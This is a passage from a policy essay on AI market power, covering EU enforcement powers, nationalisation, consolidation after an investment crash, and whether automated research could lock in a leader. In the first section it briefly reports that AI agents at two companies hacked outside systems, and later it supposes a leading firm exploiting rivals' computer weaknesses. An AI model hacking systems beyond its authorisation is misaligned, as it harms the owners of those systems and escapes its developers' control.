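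Legislatures may also act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### European powers and public ownership

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes these powers. For a company with $65 billion of annual revenue, the largest fine would be about $2 billion. Restricting a model could open part of the European market to rivals, but its developer could still sell it elsewhere. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned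 to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. That investigation would also concern safety rather than competition.

A government could go further and take over a developer, as Britain did with its telegraph companies. The price would be difficult to set. Parliament paid the main telegraph companies twenty times their annual profit, but by September 2026 Anthropic had recorded only two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf. Yet it was telling investors about a $30 trillion potential market, so its owners would want payment for future profits that may never arrive. Nationalisation would also move control from the company to the government, and the British state controlled telecommunications for 114 years.

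A public developer that competed with private ones would be more likely to weaken their control. When the British Empire's governments built their own Pacific cable, the private cable companies cut their prices before it opened. But the cable lost money for years, and a public frontier AI developer would cost far more.

### Would an investment crash help the largest firms?

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the FCC, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those in the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of their other businesses, but many smaller developers rely on investors. A developer with $3 billion in cash that spends $500 million a month more than it earns would run out in six months without new funding. If several developers ran out of money at once,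 the richest firms could buy their staff, technology and chips cheaply.

Regulators may be less willing to block mergers during a crash. American law makes it easier to buy a failing competitor if no buyer less harmful to competition is available. Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act partly because independent telephone companies said that some of them faced bankruptcy if they could not sell. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse to bail out the big technology firms. That would keep taxpayers from protecting the leading firms, but it would not stop those firms from buying smaller companies that failed.

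The best reply to Wheeler is that someone else might buy the assets. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares a possible crash to the one that came after companies laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and thinks utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. A fund that bought a $10 billion data centre for $2 billion could rent computing power to small developers for much less than the original owner could. John Mackay did something similar in the telegraph industry, where he bought bankrupt companies and combined them into Postal Telegraph, Western Union's most durable rival.

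Nandlall's comparison works better for buildings and power connections than for chips. Fibre laid in the 1990s stayed useful for decades, but AI chips go out of date within a few years. Someone who bought a data centre cheaply would still need a team that could train a frontier model. Open-weight models would survive the companies that made them, since anyone can keep a copy, but there might be nobody willing to pay to improve them. Wheeler's warning therefore seems more convincing for model developers than for companies that rent out computing power.

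### Could automated research make a short lead permanent?

Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up a company's own research. That loop could also break the historical pattern by letting the leading company stay ahead of its rivals permanently.

Faster research alone need not lengthen a leading AI company's head start. Suppose two companies have the same chips and methods, and each one's research speed depends only on how good its AI already is. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader at the same speeds, so if it starts three months behind, it stays three months behind however fast research gets.

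A three-month lead would matter much more if AI progress sped up. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a company three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long, and at two weeks, about 90 times as long. With that advantage, a leader might win most of the customers, buy up the supply of chips or find weaknesses in its rivals' computer systems before they could catch up. It would also pull further ahead if it had more chips than its rivals, or if it kept its best models private so that nobody could copy them.

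The main reason for doubt is that research also takes experiments, which need chips and time. If experiments take up 30 percent of research time and AI makes everything else instant, research becomes only about 3.3 times as fast. AI might learn to design better experiments or manage with fewer of them, so this limit could rise.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI could do the whole job. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil put the chance of an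 intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. If that is right, rivals have more than a decade to catch up, and even a case as slow as the Bell suit could finish in time.

The published rankings do not yet show a lead that is becoming permanent, but they leave out unreleased models.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would therefore affect control of the market as well as safety. If it kept the doubling time for task length near 3.6 months instead of letting it fall to one month, a company with a three-month lead would still have models that could handle tasks less than twice as long as its rivals' models could, and the rivals would have a better chance of catching up.
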